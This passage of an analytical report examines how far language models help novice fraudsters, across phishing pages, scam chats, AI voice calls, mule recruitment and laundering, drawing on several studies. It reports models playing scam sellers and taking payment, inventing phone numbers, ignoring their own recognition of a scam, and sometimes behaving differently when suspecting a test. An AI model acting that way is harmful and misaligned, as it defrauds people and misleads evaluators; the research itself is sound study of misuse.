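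The experiment shows that the separate tools work together. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because security researchers designed the chain. They don't report how long it took them, and they didn't ask a novice to build one. The chain also stops at the video and includes no shop where a victim could order the product. The experiment tested only the production of advertising material, so the claim that one person can now run a whole campaign goes well beyond it.

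A beginner might not have to build such a chain, however, if he could buy a finished one. Hughes and colleagues consider the most extreme form of this, a criminal gang in a box that one person could buy and run. They found only faint signs of it on the forums. There was almost no discussion of AI agents that could set up servers or manage the proceeds of a crime, and no market for them. Members who used agents in 2026 mostly had them do dull administrative tasks and manage bots.

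### What stronger coding agents change

Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the best available. The newest OpenAI model that Ji and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from 2025. Hughes and colleagues support their argument with a trial from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. Coding agents have improved a lot since then.

A coding agent is a program in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. The beginner no longer has to work out which part has broken, which was the problem forum members described. An agent can also test whether a page has saved something, which should reduce the hidden failures that Ji and colleagues found. In RAND's hacking exercises, an agent succeeded at tasks that almost no human participant had completed, and a login page is much simpler than those tasks. Nobody has repeated the students'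 experiment with a current agent, but probably few beginners would still fail to produce a working page with one that was willing to help.

Newer models may be less useful for building phishing pages. GPT-5 refused more often than any of the other commercial models that Ji and colleagues tested, and when it did answer, it usually produced a generic login page that did not name the impersonated company. Only about a third of its pages worked, compared with nine in ten from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Some of GPT-5's pages sent visitors to the real site without recording their details. Ji and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a restraint on harmful behaviour, but they do not claim to know the cause.

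Agents help less with the parts of technical setup that depend on other companies. Ji and colleagues left out hosting, registering web addresses and the removal of sites after complaints. An agent can rebuild a page in minutes, so the fraudster has less work to do after each removal, but he still needs another account and an address that browsers and email programs have not blocked. Daniel's cottage needs hardly any code. If the rental site closes his account after the first complaint, he has to open another under a different name, which a better page will not help him do.

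## Talking to victims and getting them to pay

A fraudster can show the same listing or page to everybody, but he has to talk to each victim separately. Daniel writes his cottage listing once, whether five families reply or 40, but each family adds more messages for him to answer. If each family sends four messages and each answer takes him three minutes, including checking what he has already told them, 40 families would take him eight hours.

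In longer frauds, most of the labour is conversation. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, roughly 260 of about 300 staff (87%) worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so handled everything else, including strategy, technology, laundering and the final extraction of money. The division needed that many people to talk to victims even though such workers typically manage dozens of conversations at once.

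A model can draft replies for the fraudster to send, or it can hold the conversation in his place. Drafting makes him faster and lets him write in languages he doesn't know. If the model holds the conversation, the number of victims no longer depends on his free time. The evidence from scam compounds is mainly about drafting, while most experiments are about models that hold the conversation.

### What the compounds have automated

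Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers and 30 had more senior jobs. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers typically pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a reply. Fewer than 35% described trials of more automated methods, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once.

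Insiders said scams were not fully automated mainly because trafficked workers were cheaper than a model, but this may no longer be true. In Squire's simulations from November 2026, a short conversation cost about 1.5 cents for both sides, or very roughly half a cent per exchange. At that rate, a week of chatting with 50 exchanges a day would cost about 1.75 dollars. The real figure would be higher, because a model has to reread more text as the conversation grows, but even ten times as much would be small next to losses that often reach tens of thousands of dollars. Syndicates may still keep their workers because they already have the buildings, training and guards, and because a faulty program could lose many victims at once.

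A beginner has no trafficked workers, so this comparison doesn't apply to him. His alternative to a model is his own spare time.

### A week with two partners

To test whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was a program running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a week-long agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but left out the romance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app in place of the fake investment platform used in a real scam.

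Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46%) installed the app that the program recommended and four (18%) installed the one that the person recommended. The volunteers also reported more trust in the program (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce a difference this large about seven times in a thousand). The difference was clearest in emotional trust, but on reliability it was small enough to be due to chance.

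The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training, so they resemble beginners more than professional scammers, who may have months of practice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a beginner could gain from a model than of whether a model could outdo a syndicate. Daniel would probably do worse than these partners because he has no training or playbook.

However, the experiment compared novices with a program that researchers had built, and did not give novices a model to use. An ordinary chatbot would have been easy to spot because it replies instantly, never writes first and doesn't account for time passing between messages, so the researchers had to build a system around the models to deal with these problems. Part of the 28-point difference in compliance is therefore due to their engineering, which a beginner would have to reproduce or buy.

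The two partners also recommended different apps. The program suggested a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew. Gressel and colleagues say they did so for lack of time or interest, reasons they call unrelated to the study. But some may have lost interest because they found the conversations dull, so those who stayed may have been the ones who got on best with their partners.

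The difference in compliance is also less certain than the difference in trust. Every volunteer received both requests, so how often chance alone would produce a gap this large depends on how many people agreed to both. It would happen about 3% of the time if all four volunteers who installed the person's app also installed the program's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

The program's attentiveness may explain much of the result. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, more than twice as many as they sent to the person. The human partners took part alongside their other duties at work, whereas the program was available all day and always asked about the volunteer's life. One volunteer described it as "a very good listener". A fraudster would benefit from that attentiveness even if the program's wording were no better than a person's. Daniel, who works shifts, could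 not be that attentive himself.

The program made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but simple excuses were enough to recover from them. Some volunteers wondered during the week whether they were talking to a machine, and nearly all of them decided they were not. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues think people were reinterpreting, in hindsight, oddities they had earlier excused.

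Participants also had to chat every day, whereas most strangers stop replying to real scammers early on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the program could have kept strangers interested through those early days, or for the months that some romance-baiting scams last. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money.

### Small advance-fee scams

Squire simulated a shorter scam, closer to Daniel's. The seller offers free patio furniture on a marketplace site and asks 70 dollars for delivery, or 35 in advance and 35 on arrival. Ten models each played this seller in 120 conversations, 30 with each of four kinds of buyer. The same model also played the buyer.

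The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Some sellers refused to take part or stopped to warn the buyer. In the 1,004 conversations where the seller stayed in its role, the buyer paid 73% of the time. At least half of the payments came by the third exchange. Running both sides of all the conversations cost about $18, or 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models.

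| Buyer | What the buyer needed before paying | Paid, where the seller kept to its role |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date and terms that did not change | 87% |
| Cautious | Also some reassurance, such as a smaller first payment | 92% |
| Guarded | Some way of finding the seller again | 21% |

These percentages depend heavily on the instructions. Squire told the cautious buyer to accept a smaller first payment as reassurance, and told the seller to offer one if the buyer hesitated. When both models followed their instructions, the buyer paid. The simulation therefore shows that models will carry out a scam conversation coherently from beginning to end, but it gives little evidence of how persuasive they are. Squire designed it to measure willingness and warns against applying the rates to people.

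The guarded buyer was harder to persuade because the seller's instructions contained no full name or phone number. Some models made these up. The most compliant model gave this buyer a phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16. The buyer couldn't check the number because Squire's rules didn't allow phone calls. A real buyer could have called it, and every number the models invented was in a range reserved for fiction.

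Using the same model as both seller and buyer creates another problem. If a company trains its model to be more suspicious, the buyer becomes harder to cheat, so the seller looks safer even if its own behavior has not changed. Squire also left out marketplace accounts and listings, which a scammer needs before the conversation can begin.

A plain description of the job was enough. This matters because a beginner like Daniel could write one without any technical skill. He would still have to connect the model to the rental site's messages or copy every message by hand. Writing a reply himself takes him three minutes. If copying took one minute, 40 families would take him two hours and 40 minutes instead of eight hours, but he still could not hold hundreds of conversations at once unless he automated the copying.

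### Refusals and other ways victims kept their money

Safety tests often count a model's refusals. In Squire's simulations, refusals accounted for less than a third of the conversations in which the buyer kept the money.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Buyer paid in advance | 737 |
| Seller agreed to take nothing before delivery | 188 |
| Seller refused to take part | 133 |
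| Buyer gave up and left | 74 |
| Seller warned the buyer | 63 |
| Nothing settled | 5 |

xAI's Grok 4.7 accounted for 120 of the 133 refusals. The other nine models refused 13 times in 1,080 conversations (about 1%), but some of them protected the buyer in other ways. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role of seller and agreed to take payment on delivery, so it received money in advance in 25 conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol received it in 90. Neither model refused more than three times, so they would score about the same on a test that counted only refusals.

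Meta's Muse often stopped selling and warned the buyer, which would help a real victim most. But in one simulated conversation, the model playing the buyer dismissed the warning as an attempt to tamper with its instructions. The seller then went back to the scam, and the buyer paid. Companies train models to distrust text that tries to change their behaviour, and that training seems to have made this buyer ignore good advice. A person would probably not make the same mistake, so the simulation may understate how much warnings help.

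Models sometimes continued even when their reasoning identified the exchange as a possible scam. Squire found signs of this recognition in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In many of these cases, the model had reasoned about whether it was being honest, sometimes deciding that it really meant to deliver the furniture, but had not considered what the buyer could lose. When the seller kept to its role, the buyer paid less often in conversations with signs of recognition (48%) than in those with readable reasoning but no such signs (85%). However, some models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Squire found signs of that suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning.

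Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, found even fewer refusals, although the criminal purpose was explicit. They simulated a social network in which models played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, and instructed the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money. One large model from Meta often did nothing, but none of the others refused more than 0.3% of the time. Mai and colleagues had found that models gave less help when a request openly described a crime, so stating the purpose seems to matter less when a model is playing a role than when somebody asks it for advice. These models were from 2024 and 2025, however, and Grok's behaviour in Squire's test shows that a later model can refuse consistently.

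Filters that check the text of a conversation may not help with slow scams. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters. The filters flagged some of them, but never for the right reason. One flagged a joke as harassment. The best of the three had flagged 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands, which contain threats and demands for money, but the romance-baiting conversations stopped before anybody asked for an investment. Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across a long conversation instead. That would be harder for a company to do if the fraudster moved between services or pasted in one message at a time.

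### Persuading models and persuading people

OpenAI's MakeMePay is the best-known test of whether a model can persuade someone to hand over money. One model plays a con artist, and another plays a target who has just received 100 dollars and has instructions to use it sensibly. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Another OpenAI model, deep research, succeeded less often but collected the most money, 21% of the amount available, or 21 dollars per conversation. Even in a game, then, getting people to pay and getting large sums from them are partly separate abilities.

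Training can lower these scores. According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*, o1 obtained a payment about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. A low score can therefore result from safety measures as well as from lack of skill.

These figures are nearly two years old, and OpenAI said when it released the GPT-4.5 results that it was reconsidering how it tests persuasion. It pointed out that real campaigns depend on personal details, repeated contact and wide distribution, which a single conversation leaves out. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to follow the company's revised safety framework. Other researchers have continued to use MakeMePay, but its results depend on how the target behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptation, *Make Me Pay*, lets researchers choose a target that is cautious, one that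 has been warned about deception, or one that wants to give the money away.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tries to make simulated targets more realistic by adding some of the biases that psychologists have found in people, such as giving new evidence too little weight. It also draws on a mathematical result showing that no single assumption about how listeners change their minds yields the best persuasive strategy in every situation. A model that does well against one simulated target may therefore do badly against another, or against a person.

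*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of MakeMePay on people. Participants in the United States exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot that asked them for money without giving a particular cause, then decided whether to pay up to $100. In the group that had only watched a video about the history of AI, 32.4% agreed to pay, offering about $61 on average. Participants knew the money was imaginary, but the researchers asked them to behave as if it were real.

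Fan and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's 57% and suggest that tests in which models talk to each other may exaggerate how easily people give in. That may be right, but the comparison is weak. The 57% came from GPT-4.5, while the people talked to GPT-4o, an older model. Probably only about 40 people took part, so the true rate could be about 15 points higher or lower. Participants might also have been more generous with imaginary money than with their own.

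The study did find that people can learn to resist a chatbot's persuasion. Another group took an interactive lesson of about 15 minutes on how language models work. Across three situations, including an appeal for a real charity, the odds that the chatbot would persuade them were 42% lower. They were also less likely to agree to give to the charity, so they resisted an honest request as well as dishonest ones.

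### Telephone calls

A family may want to telephone before sending a deposit. If Daniel has been writing to them in German with a model's help, he cannot take the call himself, but a program that combines a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice could take it for him.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI program for vishing (phishing by telephone) on 240 people. The participants played a secretary at an invented company and received three calls, not knowing that a program was making them. Two calls were harmless. In the third, the program tried to obtain one of the company's invented secrets, such as a password. It succeeded with 124 participants, or 52%. Of the 60 participants asked only to act professionally, 46 gave up the secret, compared with 20 of the 60 who were strongly warned about telephone fraud.

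These calls cost an average of 39 cents each, or about 75 cents per secret. They cost far more than the text conversations in Squire's simulations, mainly because of the synthetic voice, but were still cheap compared with a human caller. The trial had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether the program did better or worse than a beginner would have. The participants also had nothing of their own to protect, so real employees might be more careful.

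When the researchers told participants that the callers had been programs and asked about their suspicions, 82% said they had noticed immediately or after a few exchanges. Many of them must have disclosed the secret anyway, since 52% of all participants did. Participants complained about long pauses, interruptions and an unnatural speech rhythm. Newer voice software has probably reduced all three problems. Participants who rated the voice as more realistic were more likely to have disclosed something.

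The program improvised well when people asked unexpected questions, inventing names and job titles. It also made mistakes that no human caller would make. It once introduced itself using the participant's own name, and it sometimes read out an unfilled placeholder from its instructions instead of the name of the company's chief executive.

A beginner could not easily have built this program in 2024, because it took about 1,000 lines of code and combined several paid services. Later work suggests that such systems are becoming common. Squire reports that Fang and colleagues built voice agents that carried out ordinary phone scams from start to finish, and that the hacker conference DEF CON now regularly holds an AI version of its phone deception contest. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of whether people recognise synthetic voices in scam calls, notes that earlier research focused on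 success and cost and largely neglected how people perceive the caller. None of this work compares beginners who use a voice agent with beginners who make the calls themselves.

### Whether closing a large theft stays a human skill

In every insider account that Gressel and colleagues collected, low-level workers hand victims over to senior staff before the final extraction of money. Insiders explained that this final stage is short and decisive, so one mistake can waste weeks of work. Senior staff have to improvise, notice changes in the victim's mood and answer objections immediately. They also have to manage the fake investment platform, invent transactions and coordinate the laundering. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if models take over the earlier conversations.

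The insiders' practice is good evidence that the final stage is valuable, but weaker evidence that a model could not do it. Suppose a specialist persuades 50% of the victims who reach this stage, a model would persuade 45%, and each successful theft brings in 50,000 dollars (all invented figures). Using the model would cost the syndicate an average of 2,500 dollars per victim:

(0.50 − 0.45) × 50,000 = 2,500

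Using a model would save only the specialist's time, and few specialists are needed, so a syndicate would keep the specialist even if the model were almost as good. With a 70-dollar delivery fee, the same difference in skill costs 3.50 dollars per victim, and a model could make up for that by talking to more people.

A syndicate may also require the handover because it does not want workers it holds by force to control payments worth tens of thousands of dollars. This is an inference, but it would explain why the handover applies to every low-level worker, including those who have become very good at talking to victims. This reason would not apply to a model in the same way.

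Several experiments suggest that getting a victim to pay doesn't require a person. Models asked for money and got it in Squire's simulations and in MakeMePay, and people agreed to pay the chatbot that Fan and colleagues tested. The voice program improvised when people questioned it. In the seven-day experiment, people agreed to the program's request after friendly conversation more often than they agreed to the human partners' requests. But nobody in these experiments lost money, and the largest sum at stake was an imaginary 100 dollars. None tested whether a model could talk a hesitant person into transferring their savings.

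Ren and colleagues found that fraud succeeded more often in a simulated social network when private conversations could last longer. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 11% when these conversations could last 5 rounds to 60% when they could last 40, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 10% to 77%. Several weaker models started private conversations but never got a victim to transfer money, which suggests that getting paid was harder than making contact and that more capable models had overcome at least some of the difficulty. But a single mid-sized model played all the victims, and it may have given in to long persuasion in ways that a person would not.

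In the telephone trial, by contrast, longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed. Talking for longer may not have put people off, because suspicious people ask more questions and so prolong the call. The trial also tested single calls in which a stranger wanted a password, whereas the other result concerns a conversation that builds up over many messages. More time probably helps a fraudster who is building a relationship but hurts one who depends on the victim not stopping to think.

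The interviews ended in 2025, so the insiders were judging much weaker models than those available in late 2026. They also described what syndicates chose to do, and none reported a failed attempt to use a model for the final stage. A current model could plausibly handle the conversation in that stage while a person watched and stepped in when necessary.

A beginner who attempted romance-baiting would have no senior colleague to take over at the stage that syndicates trust only to their most skilled people, so he would have to rely on his own judgment or the model's. He would also need a fake platform and somewhere for the money to go. Daniel's scam has no such stage because a family that wants the cottage expects to pay a deposit. Daniel only has to answer their questions and tell them how to pay.

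## Receiving and laundering the money

When a family agrees to rent the cottage, Daniel has to tell them where to send the deposit. He needs an account that can't be traced to him, and he has to move the money on before the bank recalls it. He also has to be able to spend it, which is simple if it arrives as ordinary money and harder if it arrives as cryptocurrency or in another country.

A language model can explain these tasks, but Daniel would still need access to an account that somebody else holds to keep his own name off it. He has to trust that person not to keep the deposit, because he could hardly take them to court. The account holder also risks arrest and could identify Daniel to the police. A well-written message might persuade somebody to take that risk, but it would not make the account harder to trace.

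None of the experiments on the other stages measured how much a model helps a beginner with laundering. The evidence on this stage is mostly about why laundering is hard, so any help from a model has to be inferred from that.

### Why a stolen password is not enough

Florêncio and Herley argue that money mules limit theft, and they begin with refunds. Under a US federal rule, a bank customer who reports a theft within two days of discovering it loses at most 50 dollars, even if she kept her PIN written down with her card. Most American banks refund the full amount.

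From this rule, Florêncio and Herley infer that a password alone cannot be enough to empty an account permanently. If it were, any dishonest customer could send her savings to a secret account of her own, blame a thief, and collect a refund. The bank could neither recover the money nor prove that she had it, so she would have doubled her savings. Banks could not survive this, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password. For payments they cannot reverse, they ask for stronger proof, such as a signature at the counter or a card and PIN at a cash machine with a camera.

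The companies that phishers chose to imitate fit this reasoning. According to Florêncio and Herley, the four largest American investment firms managed about 4.75 trillion dollars, yet they attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007. PayPal handled only 12 billion dollars in payments that year, but 40% of phishing sites targeted it. Phishers probably preferred PayPal because it existed to let strangers pay each other, which made it easier for a thief to get money out. Weak security does not explain the difference, because PayPal offered customers a stronger login than Fidelity, one of the four firms, which relied on a username and password.

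A money mule lets a thief profit even if the bank reverses the transfer. In one of Florêncio and Herley's examples, a thief uses a stolen password to send 9,000 dollars to a mule. The mule keeps 900 dollars as commission and sends the other 8,100 to the thief in a payment the bank cannot reverse. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the 9,000 dollars back from the mule.

| | Before the victim complains | After the refund |
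|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, who is usually poor and may not be able to repay the bank. Florêncio and Herley therefore compare letting a customer make an irreversible transfer to making a loan. The risk of a bad debt gives a bank good reason to examine accounts that receive money and immediately send most of it on. It can ask the sender's bank to check with the sender, which may expose the fraud weeks before the sender would have noticed it.

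The last premise is that mules are much scarcer than stolen passwords. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most received only one transfer. At one transfer per mule, using all of this network's passwords would take about 303,000 mules a year. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every one that mules could handle. Even if this upper estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 100 stolen passwords for every one that mules could handle.

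Thieves also have to manage their mules. If a thief sends a mule too much money at once, the mule may keep it or the bank may become suspicious. If the thief waits, a victim may complain first, and the mule will no longer be useful. Florêncio and Herley thought that managing mules well might be harder than stealing passwords.

A thief might hope to avoid attention by taking very small amounts. Florêncio and Herley considered a theft of 10,000 dollars in 1,000 transfers of 10 dollars each. If p is the chance that somebody notices any one transfer, the thief has an even chance of escaping notice altogether only if

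(1 − p)^1000 ≥ 0.5, which gives p ≤ 0.0007

Victims would have to overlook all but about one in 1,400 of these transfers. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a thief would do better to attempt large ones.

Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen bank passwords were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses (jabenninghoff, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, 2012). The refund rule covers only consumers, so the objection weakens the claim that mules are the ones who lose the money. It has less effect on the claim that mules are necessary, because banks also recalled money stolen from organisations. In five cases from Krebs's reporting that Florêncio and Herley list, thieves took about $5.0 million, and banks blocked or reversed $4.0 million (79%). The share in each case ranged from 68% to 100%.

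Five cases that interested a journalist are not a representative sample, and they date from 2010 and 2011. Many bank transfers now arrive within seconds, which leaves less time to recall them. Faster payments help a thief only if he already has an account to receive them and a way to move the money out.

### Three banks behind most spam sales

In 2011, computer scientists found that a few banks also supported a different online business, the sale of medicines, herbal remedies, imitation watches and pirated software through spam. They placed orders with the sellers and traced the payments. They could identify the seller's bank for 76 purchases, which involved only 13 banks. After weighting each seller by how much spam advertised it, they estimated that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods.

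Sellers could replace their web hosts and web addresses much more easily than their accounts for accepting card payments. They had thousands of hosts to choose from and could buy many addresses for less than a dollar each. A new payment account took days or weeks to set up, cost more, and required checks by a bank and usually a payment processor. Many sellers were still using the same banks four months later.

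*Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, considers fighting such sellers through their payments, since the advertising makes no economic sense unless customers can pay. Brand owners and card companies tried this. According to Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*, which quotes Krebs's reporting, investigators made test purchases to find out which banks were involved. Visa and Mastercard then typically closed the seller's account within a month of a complaint.

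Sellers of counterfeit goods responded to pressure on their payments by turning to specialised card-processing services that could withstand complaints, according to a talk summary published by USENIX (2016), an association of computing researchers. The speaker considered these services essential to the sellers' continued profits. The pressure had created a market for such services, and sellers without access to one were worse off than before.

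Most of these businesses delivered something, so they are only a partial guide to fraud. A fake shop that sends nothing would probably receive complaints and lose its account sooner. A beginner might build such a shop in an afternoon with a language model, but getting permission to accept cards could easily take longer.

### How far cryptocurrency has loosened the limits

Cryptocurrency removes one of the difficulties that Florêncio and Herley described. If a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a scammer, her bank cannot reverse the transfer, and the scammer doesn't need a mule's bank account to receive it. But he still has to exchange the cryptocurrency for money he can spend, and because most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, he also has to hide where it came from.

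Many criminals pay specialists to launder their money. The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that these networks grew from a handful of active wallets (addresses that hold cryptocurrency) to nearly 1,800.

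The size of this market is uncertain. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites two estimates, over 16 billion dollars from Chainalysis and more than 100 billion from TRM, another analysis company. The companies may have counted different things, since both have to infer which wallets belong to launderers. Some of the growth since 2020 may reflect better detection.

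The growth rate reported for Chinese money laundering networks means little because the networks barely existed in 2020, so almost any later volume would produce an enormous rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn* reports that money flowing to these networks grew 7,325 times faster than money flowing from launderers to centralised exchanges, the companies where people trade cryptocurrency.

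How these services operate matters more for a beginner than their total size. Security Boulevard's *Fast-Growing Chinese Crime Networks Launder 20% of Illicit Crypto* (2026) quotes Chainalysis researchers who found the services working openly and on an industrial scale. They advertise in marketplaces that let customers rate vendors and that offer escrow, holding a customer's payment until the vendor has done the job. Escrow and ratings partly solve a problem that Florêncio and Herley described in 2011, when they argued that criminal markets could not develop far because nobody enforced agreements between criminals.

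The largest recent action against such a marketplace targeted Xinbi Guarantee in September 2026. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the marketplace had processed at least 24 billion dollars since 2022 and had more than 4,600 vendors, who sold laundering, stolen personal data and deepfake technology, among other things. The U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on it in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. In principle, a person with no criminal contacts could find a launderer on such a marketplace the way he might find a seller of ready-made kits.

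These services seem to have helped syndicates more than beginners. They operate in Chinese and suit customers who regularly move large sums. A model could translate the advertisements for Daniel, but he would still be a stranger with a few hundred dollars to launder, and a vendor might suspect him of working for the police. Escrow protects him only if the marketplace's operators are honest.

The services haven't eliminated mules either. According to Asia Times, which published part of Chainalysis's analysis, some vendors use vast networks of mules to reach mainstream cryptocurrency exchanges. Someone still has to recruit account holders, even though the services' customers no longer do. The networks received only about 10% of the money stolen in romance-baiting scams, according to Infosecurity Magazine; the rest went elsewhere or analysts could not follow it. Syndicates such as those Gressel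 and colleagues studied also do some of this work themselves.

Authorities can also still seize some money held in cryptocurrency. American authorities seized 52.8 million dollars from 52 wallets with help from Tether, which issues the currency the marketplace used. That is about 0.2% of the 24 billion dollars, though the 24 billion counts every payment since 2022, not what the marketplace held at one time. The marketplace's administrators responded by announcing a move to a currency that is harder to seize. Reddick quotes Tom Robinson, a cofounder of the analysis company Elliptic, who expects them to try to rebuild but to find it very difficult. An earlier marketplace had handled 31 billion dollars before the messaging service Telegram closed it, and criminals then moved to this one.

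### Recruiting mules with a model

Recruiting mules is the part of laundering that depends most on text, so it is where models are most likely to help. A model could write job offers in many languages and answer applicants' questions. If most mules handle only one transfer, recruiters constantly need new ones, and models are good at repetitive persuasion and cost little to use.

If the number of mules limits how much can be stolen, as Florêncio and Herley argue, a tool that doubled the number of mules could double theft. A modest improvement in recruitment could therefore increase theft more than a large improvement in phishing.

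Banks can reduce the effect because they soon freeze accounts that receive stolen money and can warn recruits before they send it on. A fraudster who writes a better job offer still doesn't control that warning. When Florêncio and Herley wrote in 2010, some banks already made customers sign a statement about scams before an irreversible transfer, and Chase's form asked them to confirm that they were not forwarding money for somebody else.

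The best-documented criminal use of language models is by the compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. Those workers had nothing to do with laundering, so their accounts cannot show whether the people who recruit mules use models too. A beginner who recruited a mule with a model's help would have to judge for himself whether that person was likely to keep the money or go to the police.

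### Forged documents and identity checks

Offenders can also keep their names off an account by opening it in a false name. Criminals did this long before generative AI. SecurityWeek described accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas, opened bank accounts with fake passports and received stolen money in them. The article calls mules the "bottleneck" of fraud. Gressel and colleagues report that workers in the compounds registered social media accounts with purchased identities, and that such profiles often cost $70 to $100. An AI-forged document should therefore be compared with a human forger's work or a purchased identity.

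AI-generated images and video do appear in reports of criminals getting past identity checks, but the clearest cases do not involve banks:

- Hughes and colleagues found forum members discussing deepfaked images and video as a way to verify accounts. Romance fraudsters commonly discussed using AI tools to pass identity checks on large social media sites.
- One forum member who sold sexual content under an invented identity claimed to use real-time voice cloning and, in rare cases, live deepfake video. These were for customers who doubted that the person was real.
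- At least three quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported the routine use of synthetic media, such as face-swapping in short video calls with victims.

In all these cases, the users relied on models that produce images, voices or video, which a language model could not have replaced. Where anything is known about the users, they do not appear to be beginners. The forum member had spent money on equipment and software over several months, and the insiders worked for syndicates. It is also easier to fool a victim who wants to believe than a bank that compares documents with official records.

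Even a perfect forgery would get a thief only one account. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley noted that American banks required an official document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch to open an account. Many people now open accounts online, so an applicant may not have to appear in person. But in Florêncio and Herley's example, the bank freezes each account after five transfers, so the thief needs a new account for every five victims. Cheap forgeries would lower the cost of each attempt, but the thief would still have to get past the bank's checks for every new account.

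### Answering the bank's questions

When a bank asks a customer about an unusual payment, a model could help write a plausible answer. It might help most if the account holder does not speak the bank's language well. A voice program like the one in the telephone trial could also take a call.

However, a good answer is less likely to persuade a bank than a victim, because the bank can check it. It can see where the money came from and ask the sender's bank whether that customer authorised the payment. If the customer reports a theft, the mule's explanation won't matter, however convincing it is. A model may therefore delay discovery in some cases without preventing it. How long the delay would last, and whether a beginner could use it, is guesswork.

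Hughes and colleagues found no market on forums for AI services that handle criminal proceeds. They point out that older tools could in theory already automate much of this work.

### Small deposits and large investments

How much laundering a beginner has to do depends on the fraud. The table compares four kinds, based on the obstacles that banks, card companies and cryptocurrency issuers create.

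| Fraud | How the money arrives | Who can intervene | Laundering the fraudster needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advance-fee scam | As usable money, through a payment app or bank transfer | The app or bank, after a complaint | Little for one payment, but more accounts as complaints accumulate |
| Theft with a bank password | As a transfer that the bank can reverse | The victim's bank and the mule's bank | A mule for almost every theft |
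| Fake shop that takes cards | Through an account for accepting card payments | The card company or payment processor | New accounts as complaints close the old ones |
| Large investment fraud | Often as cryptocurrency | Exchanges and currency issuers, by freezing funds | A way to hide and convert large sums |

Small deposits are difficult because a fraudster needs many of them. Suppose an account lasts for five payments, as in Florêncio and Herley's example, and Daniel asks each family for 300 dollars. He would receive 1,500 dollars before he needed another account, so he would need 34 deposits and seven accounts to make 10,000 dollars.

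A scammer who used models to hold more conversations would need more accounts to receive the money. In Squire's simulations, models obtained 737 payments for about 18 dollars in running costs. At five payments per account, a scammer who got as many payments from real people would need 148 accounts. That number may be too high, since many people who lose 35 or 70 dollars never report it, and an account could then last much longer. But getting enough accounts would still take the scammer far more time than a model could save him in writing.

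Large investment frauds involve few but much larger payments. Krebs estimated that each mule was worth slightly less than 10,000 dollars to a criminal gang, so a single 50,000-dollar theft would have required at least six mules. Losses in romance-baiting often exceed that amount, which helps explain why syndicates have victims pay in cryptocurrency and assign laundering to senior staff. A beginner who stole such a sum would have to find a launderer he could trust with all of it.

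The risk of arrest also differs. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers. Many of these scammers work in compounds whose managers have arranged protection from local officials, and the compounds are often in a different country from the victims. Daniel has no such protection, although the police may not pursue a complaint about a $300 deposit.

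## What police and company case reports show

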